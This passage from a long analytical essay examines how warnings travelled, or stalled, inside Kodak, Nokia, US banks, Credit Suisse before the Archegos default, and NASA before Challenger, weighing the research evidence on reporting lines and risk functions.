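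Replying to another reader, Shih acknowledged that he had seen only "a limited slice of history". He and Waybright could both be right about the years they knew best. Shih also concedes that management did not fully grasp how digital photography would affect printing. Kodak had expected to sell paper and chemicals for digital pictures, but people mostly looked at the pictures on screens. Barabba had treated the quality of digital prints as one of the obstacles to digital photography, but print quality mattered much less once people stopped printing.

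*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, *Business History Review*, 2025) goes further than Shih and describes a company that tried to renew itself for decades. Kodak assigned 22 researchers to work on electronic sensors in 1972, and from the early 1980s it spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. In 1987 it introduced a set of devices for handling electronic images, and CBS News used one in 1989 to get pictures out of Tiananmen Square despite a Chinese block on video satellite links. In 1994 Apple began selling a digital camera that Kodak had designed and built, and 80,000 sold in the first year. Kodak led the US market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005.

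Kodak also tried to escape photography altogether. Its first plain-paper copier, introduced in 1975, was so good that a Xerox executive compared the effect on his company to an atomic bomb. By 1978 Kodak had more than half the market for high-volume copiers. Xerox then improved its machines, and by 1984 Kodak's share had fallen below 20 percent. In 1988 Kodak paid $5.1 billion for Sterling Drug, a pharmaceutical company, and took on so much debt that it struggled to invest in new medicines. It sold the business in 1994. (Mui says Kodak got back about half of what it had paid, but the prices Vinokurova and Kapoor list for the parts add up to almost $6.2 billion.)

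Ty Govatos, a securities analyst, complained about Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography", which he thought was losing $200 million to $400 million a year. His complaint suggests that Kodak was not in denial about digital photography. Fisher expected digital products to break even in 1997, but Kodak lost $440 million on them that year, and the digital business did not break even until 2003. Fisher later said that Kodak had expected digital photography to come fast and had needed an interim strategy when it didn't.

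Vinokurova and Kapoor think Kodak judged each new business against the exceptional profits of film, without knowing when customers would want digital cameras. Film kept selling well enough to make the alternatives look like mistakes. Mui also gives film's profits a large role, but he thinks they stopped Kodak from trying alternatives, while Vinokurova and Kapoor think they made it hard for Kodak to persist with them.

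Kodak had created the market for snapshots, largely through advertising. In *Missed Moments*, a thesis based on Kodak's archives, Moon (2019) argues that the company's great misstep was having little desire to do the same for digital photography. If so, Kodak had some control over the ten years in Barabba's forecast. However, Sony wanted a consumer market in 1981, and it took six years to bring the Mavica to market, by which time the product was aimed mainly at newspapers. Advertising also could not have done much to speed up printing at home, where an inkjet printer could still take ten minutes to print one large colour photograph in 1996.

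According to Mui, Kodak's managers received the warning and failed to act on it. Shih's account suggests that, at least by 1997, they had taken the threat seriously and had little room to respond. Vinokurova and Kapoor's evidence makes it hard to argue that Kodak ignored the threat even in the 1980s, when its budgets, business units and products all changed. But it doesn't show that Barabba caused those changes. Kodak was already working on sensors when he arrived, and Vinokurova and Kapoor credit Sony's demonstration with forcing senior managers to take a digital future seriously. Kodak did respond to the threat, but nobody can say how much of that response was due to the study.

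Acting on the forecast more fully might not have saved Kodak either. In 1994, under Fisher, the company shed its chemical and drug businesses to concentrate on photography and digital imaging, which is roughly what a believer in Barabba's forecast might have recommended. Fujifilm, its smaller rival, used its knowledge of chemistry to move into medicines and cosmetics, and survived. Shih thinks Kodak might have done better with a similar strategy, perhaps by keeping its chemical business, but that its leaders would have found it very hard to give up a great consumer brand.

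## Nokia: warnings that stopped between middle and top managers

The Finnish company Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold worldwide in 2007. In 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Nokia lost its lead within about four years of the iPhone's launch, whereas Kodak had about two decades between its first warnings and the collapse of film.

Nokia's top managers heard early that Apple would enter the phone market, but they were not told plainly how badly Nokia's own answer to the iPhone was going. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, attribute this largely to fear. Top managers, afraid of competitors and shareholders, demanded new phones fast. Middle managers feared their superiors and each other, so they promised phones they doubted they could deliver and kept quiet about the delays.

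### The warning about Apple

Timo Partanen worked in Nokia's strategy and market-intelligence organisation from about 2001 to 2009. He recalled in *Inside Nokia's iPhone Warning*, an episode of the podcast The Innovation Show, that his team had watched Apple buy FingerWorks, which made multi-touch interfaces, and recruit wireless engineers. The team told top management that Apple was entering the phone business.

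Warnings about the iPhone and touch screens reached Nokia's top managers. A manager told Vuori and Huy that Nokia had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch. When the chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, received an emailed market review showing that Nokia had no touch screens in development, he forwarded it to his subordinates with the words "Please take action on this." Another manager remembered him raising touch screens at every meeting of the executive group. Confidential documents from the time confirm that top managers gave the matter high priority.

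Staff warned again the day after Apple unveiled the iPhone, in a presentation dated 10 January 2007 and described in 80 Level's *9 Nokia Employees Warned About iPhone But No One Listened*. The presentation named the iPhone's touch interface as a major threat, according to Android Authority's *Nokia knew to fear the iPhone all the way back in 2007* (2025). Mezha reported that it recommended that Nokia develop its own touch interface and appoint a chief architect for user experience. Partanen recalled that his team's analysis also predicted that Apple would take 30 percent of the market for phones costing more than €300. The presentation became public in 2025, when the Nokia Design Archive opened at Aalto University. Because it was written at the time, it is better evidence of the warning than later recollections.

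This warning had some effect, because Kallasvuo added touch screens to managers' goals. But the alarm behind those goals did not reach middle managers. Partanen thought they read the hardware specifications in his team's analysis and concluded that the iPhone was nothing special. Several middle managers told Vuori and Huy that they had considered it a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection that Nokia's best models had. Nokia was also still selling old-fashioned keyboard smartphones in huge numbers.

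Top managers encouraged this complacency. In early 2007 Kallasvuo said publicly that nothing he had seen from Apple required Nokia to change its thinking. One top manager later said he could not admit that Symbian, Nokia's smartphone operating system, was no good, because he feared for its sales and thought the staff had to believe in it.

Another Nokia foresight effort, the WorldMap project, scanned technology and customer needs every year from 2001 and narrowed the results to about ten topics. Its staff then looked for an "owner" inside the company to explore each one. *Strategic Planning and Organizational Flexibility in Turbulent Environments*, a comparison of Shell and Nokia, argues that this work did harm. In its account, Nokia correctly predicted that phones would become small computers, bet early on Symbian, and grew so confident in the bet that it underestimated Apple and Google.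 The article also says Nokia's scanning failed to anticipate the two companies' arrival, which is hard to reconcile with Partanen's account and the managers' memories, at least for Apple. The argument about overconfidence could still hold, since Nokia could have seen Apple coming and still trusted Symbian too much.

Partanen complained that intelligence never became part of product planners' routine work. Vuori and Huy describe corporate market intelligence as a channel to top managers, though they do not say which executive it reported to. By their account, it served those managers well, but the people building the phones had little idea how good the competition was.

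### Who built the software

Nokia had five product units, each responsible for a segment of the market, such as music phones. Together they ran 40 to 50 phone programmes a year. Separate software units developed Symbian and its intended replacement, MeeGo, and adapted the software to each new phone. Most requests came from top managers through the product units, although the software managers also dealt with top managers directly. The executive group approved the main technical choices.

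The software units wrote the code but had little control over their workload. Each product unit could persuade top management that its phone would be late, or wouldn't sell, without special changes to Symbian, the operating system. Nokia also moved people from Symbian to individual phones. Programmers kept adding to an old design they never had time to modernise, and each addition made the next phone harder to finish.

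A software manager who wanted to say that all this was impossible had to tell the executives who approved the work, in front of the product units that were asking for it.

### Looking for fear in 76 interviews

Vuori and Huy studied the years 2005 to 2010. Between November 2012 and February 2014, they did 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews averaged about 80 minutes. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events and checked the answers against internal reports, emails and notes, as well as nearly 1,000 articles and books.

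Vuori and Huy then labelled almost 2,000 passages of the transcripts. The first labels stayed close to what people had said, for example that someone had hidden bad usability results or waited for a colleague to mention a problem first. They then grouped these labels into themes, such as over-optimistic reporting, and worked out how one theme led to another. They coded a passage as fear when a person described a possible harm to themselves that they could not fully control, said they had been afraid, or remembered a physical reaction such as a racing heart. Vuori and Huy treated a fear as shared when several people described it with the same cause. They also noticed other emotions, but fear came up most often and seemed to explain the most.

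Many of the stories concerned Jorma Ollila, chief executive from 1992 to 2006 and chairman until 2012. Interviewees described him as shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and one consultant said it was very hard to tell him things he didn't want to hear. A software manager remembered him warning an audience of research staff that 15 percent of them would be gone within a year if things went on as they were. People told similar stories about other executives.

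Fear of colleagues also discouraged criticism. One senior software manager said that nobody criticised another unit in front of the chief executive, because that unit would criticise theirs at the first chance. Nokia reorganised so often that people sometimes had to reapply for their own jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers.

### From a softened report to a missed deadline

Software managers began softening their warnings when they promised delivery dates. Top managers asked for a phone by a certain date, software managers raised concerns, the top managers pressed harder, and the software managers agreed. One software manager who kept objecting said that someone else always said yes, and that his own responsibilities were then cut. A product manager described getting resources as sales work, in which promising something early mattered more than being right about it.

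Once work had begun, the managers hid the delays. One software unit knew it would be late but waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so that it could take an extra six weeks without reporting its own. A manager recalled that a supervisor told staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better, then presented the chart to more senior executives. Nokia's managers removed bad news on purpose, whereas the managers in the earlier arithmetic lost warnings at random.

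The executives had trouble noticing this because none of the top team was a software expert. An engineer could have picked up a prototype and seen how much was missing, but the executives had to rely on what people told them. They preferred people with a confident plan to people who, as one of them put it, theorised endlessly.

One top manager explained that products came out a year or two late, but in conversation they were always a month or two from ready. Such estimates discouraged longer repairs, because nobody starts a six-month repair on a phone that is due in two months. Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, was about eighteen months late, in theory enough time for three such repairs. Nokia spent that time on patches because no one admitted in advance that the phone would be so late.

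The 5800 still sold well, which probably made the problem worse. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97 to beat the iPhone. One top manager called it a "total fiasco" that did not work, and another said the failure was a surprise. Nokia tested its next challenger, the N8, thoroughly and kept delaying the launch because the phone still wasn't good enough. It came out about a year late and still lagged behind its rivals. The delays were part of the reason Kallasvuo lost his job in September 2010.

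### What the board changed

Kallasvuo's successor, Stephen Elop, spent his first six months devising a new strategy with the management team and a lot of help from consultants. In February 2011 Nokia announced that its smartphones would run Microsoft's Windows Phone. By 2012 these phones were also selling below target.

In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) compared how Nokia's leaders handled the two crises, in 2007–2010 and 2012–2013. They drew on 121 interviews, 76 of them from the first study. Nine were with board members.

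They found that board meetings in the first period were formal, with polished presentations, a few questions and little debate about strategy. Interviewees described influential board members who did not want to hear about the iPhone. Ollila later said that strategic options were the chief executive's responsibility and that capable people should be allowed to work undisturbed. Nokia's internal strategy team worked on improving the existing plan, and nobody required it to question that plan. Consultants who raised the iPhone threat met hostility from the managers who had hired them.

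Risto Siilasmaa, a board member since 2009, became chairman in 2012 and first set rules for how board members and executives spoke to each other. They were to assume good intentions and debate passionately but respectfully. When someone broke the rules, he spoke to them privately, and once a board member apologised to an executive in front of everyone at the next meeting. Presentations to the board began to include a slide headed "What keeps me up at night", which made reporting worries part of the chief executive's job.

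The board also stopped accepting a single plan and required managers to develop several options. They had to keep all of them open, even when they were exhausted and thought two were obviously the best. The options included getting better terms from Microsoft, switching to Google's Android and selling the phone business. In late spring 2012 the group began to consider what would happen if Microsoft made its own devices, and that summer Microsoft announced a tablet.

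Outside consultants and the internal strategy team then analysed the figures for each option, and sometimes two consulting firms examined the same one. The managers could find no reason why Microsoft would agree to better terms. They also worked out what would happen if Nokia sold its other businesses and spent everything on switching to Android, and success still looked impossible. An investment bank showed that the smartphone business, which executives had thought of as the company's most valuable part, had a negative value.

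The unpopular alternative was Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture that made equipment for mobile networks. Nokia's board had been trying to get rid of it for years, and hardly anyone was enthusiastic when the chief financial officer suggested buying Siemens's half. After several rounds of analysis, the purchase began to look reasonable. In 2013 Nokia bought out Siemens for $2.2 billion and agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion. Nokia's market value rose from about $6 billion in June 2012 to $25 billion in December 2013.

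The board's methods plausibly made this decision easier. Even proposing to abandon phones would have been hard in the earlier boardroom. Some evidence from the time supports this contrast. A consulting firm's presentation to top managers in spring 2010 contained only ways to improve Symbian, whereas in July 2012 Siilasmaa said publicly that Nokia had contingency plans in case Windows phones failed.

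But Nokia also had a new chief executive, far less money and a willing buyer for the phones. Good analysis can't be the whole explanation either, since consultants had also helped with the Windows strategy. The board improved its conversations with top managers, but the bad news about Symbian had got stuck between middle and top managers. By 2012 Nokia was buying its smartphone operating system from Microsoft, and the most important bad news was in the sales figures, which frightened software managers couldn't soften. Nokia may therefore have stopped depending on the managers involved in the earlier problem without ever fixing it.

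### How far to trust the account

Everyone in the first study spoke after Nokia had lost, when frightened middle managers and misinformed executives both had reasons to prefer this explanation. *The Collapse of Nokia's Mobile Phone Business* warns that outsiders, too, praised Nokia's management while the company was winning and criticized it once the company was losing. Memories also change over time. One top manager recalled being horrified to learn, apparently in 2005, that the iPhone would run iOS, but Apple adopted that name only in 2010.

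To address these problems, Vuori and Huy showed their model to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and asked specifically for objections. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. The best support comes from documents written before the collapse. A consultant's report from 2007 identified a lack of courage as a problem at Nokia, and two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 describe fear among their colleagues.

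People at Nokia were probably afraid, but it is less clear that fear, rather than ordinary self-interest, made them mislead their bosses. When Vuori and Huy asked one manager whether he had acted from "pure cognitive self-interest calculation", he compared putting off reporting a problem to putting off the dentist, knowing that delay would make it worse. But few people would say yes to a question worded that way. A manager who gets a budget by promising the impossible, while an honest colleague loses responsibilities, has a reason to mislead their bosses even without being afraid.

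The two studies are also in tension. In the first, top managers were terrified of the iPhone and made bad decisions because middle managers misled them. In the second, based largely on the same interviews, top managers knew analytically that they should question the Symbian strategy but avoided doing so because the consequences were painful. Both accounts can be true, since top managers could have known that Symbian was inferior without knowing how late the improvements were. But if they already knew it was inferior, they would have learned less from a franker report.

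Technology is an alternative explanation for Nokia's decline. Apple built the iPhone's software on the operating system it had developed for its computers, and Nokia's executives knew that MeeGo would take years. Frank reports would not have shortened that work, though they might have persuaded Nokia to buy outside software sooner. Samsung tried several operating systems, including Symbian, before concentrating on Android, and it was seemingly the only traditional phone maker to prosper. Between 2007 and 2010, Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 percent to 2 percent, and Sony Ericsson's fell from 9 percent to 3 percent. Unless middle managers at those companies were also terrified, something else was hurting all three.

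After Nokia adopted Windows for its phones, it no longer had to build its own operating system, yet the phones still sold poorly. One top manager told Vuori and Huy that Nokia had paid small developers to fill Microsoft's app store with thousands of applications, but that perhaps the most important ones were missing. Customers were by then choosing between collections of software and services, which suggests that part of Nokia's problem was a weak collection. Better internal reporting could not have supplied the missing software and services, though it might have helped in 2008, when competition between these collections was only beginning.

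### Whether another reporting line would have helped

Software managers already had formal and informal contact with top managers, and Vuori and Huy conclude that a lack of channels can't explain why the software managers stayed silent. Giving them a more direct line to executives they feared would have achieved little. The usual remedy, reporting to the board, would have meant reporting to a board that Ollila chaired.

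Candour was not enough either. One software leader, who had made important inventions and earned millions of euros at Nokia, confronted top managers openly, and they sidelined him. Partanen, whose job was to study the market rather than build phones, said that his pessimistic forecasts had hurt his standing with the business units.

Fear did more damage at Nokia than at Apple because Nokia's executives could not check what frightened people told them. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs frightened his managers too. But Jobs understood the product and for six months spent part of every day helping to refine the iPhone's display, so his staff could hardly mislead him about its progress.

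A different reporting line might have helped. Vuori and Huy describe no group outside the software and product units whose job was to tell top managers the true state of the software. If the people who ran the usability tests had reported to someone who had not promised a launch date, the managers who hid bad results would have found them harder to hide. The testers would still have needed an executive willing to listen, and protection from the next reorganisation.

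## Bank risk officers and foresight units: studies of many firms

Researchers can roughly compare banks that had different reporting lines, whereas the histories of Shell, Kodak and Nokia can't show what each company would have done under a different one. Listed American banks describe their risk management in public filings, and they all faced the same financial crisis in 2007, so researchers can look up whom a bank's chief risk officer reported to in 2006 and then see how badly the bank did.

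### The reporting line at 85 banks

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 US banks. Small banks rarely disclosed enough about their risk management, so the test of reporting lines covers only 85 of the larger ones. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had a different arrangement or no chief risk officer. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

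The main outcome was the return to shareholders from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in this group lost 26 percent. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, capital, lending, board membership and earlier returns. Compared with the 72 other banks, those where the risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more, and those where the officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less. Profits over the two crisis years, as a share of the bank's 2006 equity, were 9.5 points higher where the officer reported to the board and 16.6 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

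These gaps are suspiciously large for a difference in one reporting line, and they are imprecise. The published statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and of almost nothing to 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive. The results held with a longer crisis period, a different measure of returns and an adjustment for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis. But every check used the same thirteen banks or fewer, and none of the checks in the paper leaves out one bank at a time to test whether the result depends on a single bank.

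All six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on their bank's executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the board of directors. A seat on the executive board made no detectable difference by itself.

Having a board risk committee was linked to returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was linked to a gain of about 5 points. On these figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee. The average committee met about four times.

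Aebi and colleagues explain the main result by a conflict of interest. The chief executive wants growth and the risk officer wants to limit the risks the bank takes to get it, so a risk officer who reports to the chief executive tends to lose. But they also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse, and they suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, it is unclear why a board would listen to a risk officer more than a chief executive would. Perhaps the seven boards that had the risk officer report to them were already unusually cautious.

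The study also covers only bad years. Its conclusion concedes that a stronger risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal times.

### The standing of the risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more years and used a broader measure. Their sample was 72 listed companies from among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they built a risk management index from six facts:

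- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A statistical procedure then weighted the six measures by how they varied together. None of them records whom the risk officer reports to. The index measures the risk officer's standing and the board's attention, so a bank could score well even if its risk officer reported to the chief executive.

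The main outcome, tail risk, was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days. The typical figure was 4.7 percent. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index, a moderately large step, had a figure of about 4.4 percent the following year. In comparisons of each bank with itself in other years, the same step corresponded to a figure of about 4.1 percent. Banks that had scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. Outside the crisis years, shareholders of high-scoring banks earned no more than those of other banks.

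These are all outcomes, and the index might be linked to them even if no risk officer changed a decision. The banks' choices of what to hold are the closest evidence of whether they acted on warnings. Aebi and colleagues cite an earlier draft of Ellul and Yerramilli's paper that linked a high index to smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities and less trading in derivatives. In the 2012 version, the link with mortgage securities disappears once Ellul and Yerramilli allow for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them, and they find no reliable link with derivatives trading.

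They also tried to separate the risk officer's influence from the board committee's. During the crisis, better oversight by the committee seemed to account for the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans, while higher relative pay for the officer was associated with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither measure alone predicted changes in a bank's tail risk.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

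Both studies may therefore be measuring caution that the banks already had. Aebi and colleagues used the reporting line from 2006 to explain results in 2007 and 2008, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting line. They acknowledge that something else might have caused both and that they could not rule this out.

Ellul and Yerramilli did more to address this problem, and some of their findings suggest it is serious. They found that the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and improved it no faster than other banks. If banks chose their risk controls to suit the risks they run, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most. The results suggest instead that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its controls and its losses.

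Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed attitude to risk, and the link between the index and tail risk remained in that comparison. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. The study therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude can't explain what its peers did, so the predicted index should be free of that effect. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk.

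This method works only if the peers' changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk. That is debatable, because a 1999 law removed some restrictions on banks, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes cannot explain their whole result, which seems right. Their evidence that a strong risk function reduces risk is better than Aebi and colleagues' evidence that reporting to the board does, but it concerns rank, pay and committee meetings.

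### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse was one of ten investment banks that Ellul and Yerramilli added to their sample as a check. In March 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, whose previous firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, documents the warnings almost week by week.

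Archegos bet on shares through swaps. If a share rose, Credit Suisse paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid Credit Suisse. The bank hedged its position, for example by buying the shares, so its main risk was that prices would fall and Archegos would be unable to pay. To protect itself, it took a deposit, called margin. In 2019 Archegos asked for better terms, and the bank cut its standard margin on the swaps from an average of about 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if a $100 million position doubled in value, a $7.5 million deposit would cover less than 4 percent of it.

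Two teams watched this exposure, corresponding to the first two lines of the three lines model. Prime Services Risk was embedded in the business that served Archegos, and its head reported to the head of that business. Credit Risk Management was independent of the business and set limits on the bank's potential losses. From February 2020, the head of Prime Services Risk was a former salesman who had covered Archegos for years and had never held a risk job. He replaced a colleague who had died in an accident.

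Both teams saw the bank's exposure to Archegos exceed its limits. The limit on potential exposure if Archegos defaulted was $20 million. The exposure was more than ten times that by April 2020 and almost $530 million by August. Many risk staff distrusted this measure because the bank had changed how it was calculated. But they also had a measure of the loss in a simulated market crash, which reached $828 million in late July against a limit of $250 million.

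The bank responded largely by changing the test. The business asked to measure Archegos against a "Bad Week", in which developed markets fell 20 percent, instead of a severe crash of 30 percent. The independent team agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. In January 2021 the team lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed no more than $10 million for a client with that rating. The investment bank's chief risk officer approved the increase.

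Around September 2020, the independent team's analyst for Archegos told his supervisor that a salesperson was running the embedded unit while learning the job from people he did not trust "to have a backbone". The supervisor agreed that the unit was not managing Archegos properly. They raised their concerns with the unit, which assured them that it was making progress.

The independent team also raised Archegos with a committee that the bank had set up after losing $214 million on another fund. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it, and the head of equities was a member. At its first meeting, in September 2020, the committee heard that Archegos had some of the largest simulated losses of any hedge fund client. It set no deadline and asked the independent team to report any changes. It did not discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

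In February 2021 the independent team proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion of margin. The business refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and eventually obtained $500 million. Meanwhile, the bank's software engineers calculated that its existing rules for Archegos's other account would require an extra $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the embedded unit's head passed this figure to the independent team. He asked for looser rules, which required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

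The committee met again on 8 March and decided to move Archegos to the new rules within a couple of weeks or, failing that, to ask for $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin above the required minimum, with the approval of both risk teams. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer were told about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, and neither could recall hearing of it before. Archegos defaulted two days later.

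The embedded unit behaved much as critics of such units would expect. It worried about losing the client, sided with the client on margin and apparently withheld an awkward figure. The independent team had the same alarming figures and a separate reporting line, but it also gave way. When its junior staff objected, their seniors accepted the business's excuses and even repeated the argument that a sudden demand for margin might damage the relationship with Archegos.

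The independent team's powers were also weaker than they looked. It set limits, but breaking one did not automatically stop Archegos from trading. In February the two risk teams had arranged that no money should go to Archegos without their approval, but the bank might have had no legal right to keep the excess margin. The bank did have a contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice. Using it in the autumn would have meant confronting the client, and nobody with the authority to do that did.

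Having the group's chief risk officer report to the board, the arrangement that did so well in Aebi and colleagues' study, could hardly have helped while he had not heard of Archegos. The warning reached a committee below him and went no further. Nobody had softened it much on the way, unlike the delivery dates that Nokia's managers softened. The committee saw in March that Archegos had $20 billion of positions with the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client of the same kind.

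Other causes mattered. About 40 percent of the managing directors in the risk function had left since 2019. The business had two heads, and neither believed he was responsible for Archegos, though both received weekly reports that mentioned it. The directors who commissioned the Credit Suisse inquiry had an interest in finding that nobody had told the board. But emails and minutes from the time support its main account, so it relies less on memory than the Nokia interviews do.

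### Influence without a better place on the chart

In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years. They studied what the managers do day to day to get attention, which the bank statistics don't cover. Mikes also co-wrote the study of risk staff at JP Morgan's private bank.

Earlier research had mostly explained the influence of such experts by their formal position and personal connections. Hall and colleagues also studied connections, but gave a central role to "toolmaking", their term for how risk managers adopt, use and rework their tools. They describe experts in a company as competing for managers' attention in a marketplace for information. A risk manager who designs a report that managers rely on has an advantage in that competition, no matter who supervises the risk manager.

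The Archegos case fits this view. The bank's measure of potential exposure warned early and correctly, but staff had stopped believing it after the change of method, so they took each breach for another fault in the model. Repairing that tool, or replacing it with one that traders trusted, might have done more than moving the analyst to another department. But the same staff trusted the simulated crashes more, and the business still negotiated a milder crash scenario. Two banks are too few to show how often good tools make up for a weak position.

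### What surveys of foresight units measure

Researchers have run similar tests of corporate foresight, the work of planners and forecasters like those at Shell and Kodak. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in 2008 and checked the companies' results in 2015. Of the 467 companies they invited, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers.

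In their survey, Rohrbeck and Kum compared how much foresight each company needed with how well developed its foresight was. They scored how complex and how changeable the company's surroundings were, and took the higher score as its need. They also scored the company on noticing change, working out what it means, and trying out responses, and took the lowest score as its maturity. For example, a company in a very volatile industry might need level four. If it was excellent at noticing change but reached only level two in trying out responses, its maturity was two, and it was "in danger". Only 36 percent of the companies had exactly the level they needed. Another 16 percent had more, which Rohrbeck and Kum call "neurotic", and the rest had too little.

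By 2015, companies with the right amount had an average profitability of 16 percent, against an industry average of 12 percent. Their market value had grown by 75 percent since 2008, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample. Profit data were available for only 70 of the companies originally surveyed, and market values for only 42.

To test whether well-run companies simply have both good foresight and good profits, Rohrbeck and Kum checked profits in 2008. The most profitable companies were then less well prepared than the least profitable, which they take as a sign that foresight needs years to pay off. But companies at the bottom of their industry have more room to rise, and some recover regardless of foresight. Recovery alone would not obviously carry them past their rivals, so the result is still interesting, but it is not strong evidence. Only about 20 of the companies in the analysis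 of who rose and who fell had the right amount of foresight, and for these comparisons they treated any difference above 15 percent as significant instead of calculating how likely it was to arise by chance.

The survey's bigger limitation for the question of placement is that it measured maturity and had no question about whom the foresight staff reported to. The closest questions were whether foresight was linked to strategy, research, marketing and other functions, and whether top management initiated it. A firm with a central foresight unit and a firm with an embedded one could give identical answers. The respondents were managers in areas such as innovation, market research and foresight, so many were rating work close to their own.

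The survey gives a little more detail on placement in its descriptions of ten companies that had the right amount of foresight and either rose within their industry or stayed at the top of it. A maker of fashion and fragrances had a central foresight unit that studied what customers would want next. A car manufacturer integrated its foresight team into strategy, product development, research and marketing. Both moved from average profitability to the top fifth of their industry. Among the companies that did badly, an aircraft producer did market research but had no systematic way of using it in strategic decisions. Rohrbeck and Kum found no tangible value from its foresight beyond the documents it produced.

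## NASA and Boeing: moving safety staff and engineers out of the programme line

NASA reorganised its safety staff after the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, and the new head of safety reported to the head of the agency. Boeing took its engineers out of the aircraft programmes' reporting lines in 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes. Both organisations later had another serious accident. The bank studies compared different companies, while these cases compare the same organisation before and after a change. The comparison is rough because both organisations changed much else at the same time.

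### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Marshall's project managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager in Houston, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters.

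On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them seal too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

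The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony on what followed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes alone and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, changed the recommendation to one in favour of launching.

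Given what Hardy had said, Thiokol in effect had the authority to stop the launch that night, but its managers gave it up. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund testified that he had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, whereas in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that the motor was ready. The engineers could not prove that it would fail, because Boisjoly had no figures for the effect of cold and hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F.

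The warning then stalled again, this time inside NASA. Marshall's deputy project manager thought Aldrich should hear of Thiokol's concerns, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass them on. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, which he thought should be handled at his own level. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of Thiokol's objections when Challenger took off. The launch director later testified that he would have waited for 53°F if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

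### The safety staff nobody called

Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote, in its chapter on what it called the silent safety programme, that it was surprised no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony.

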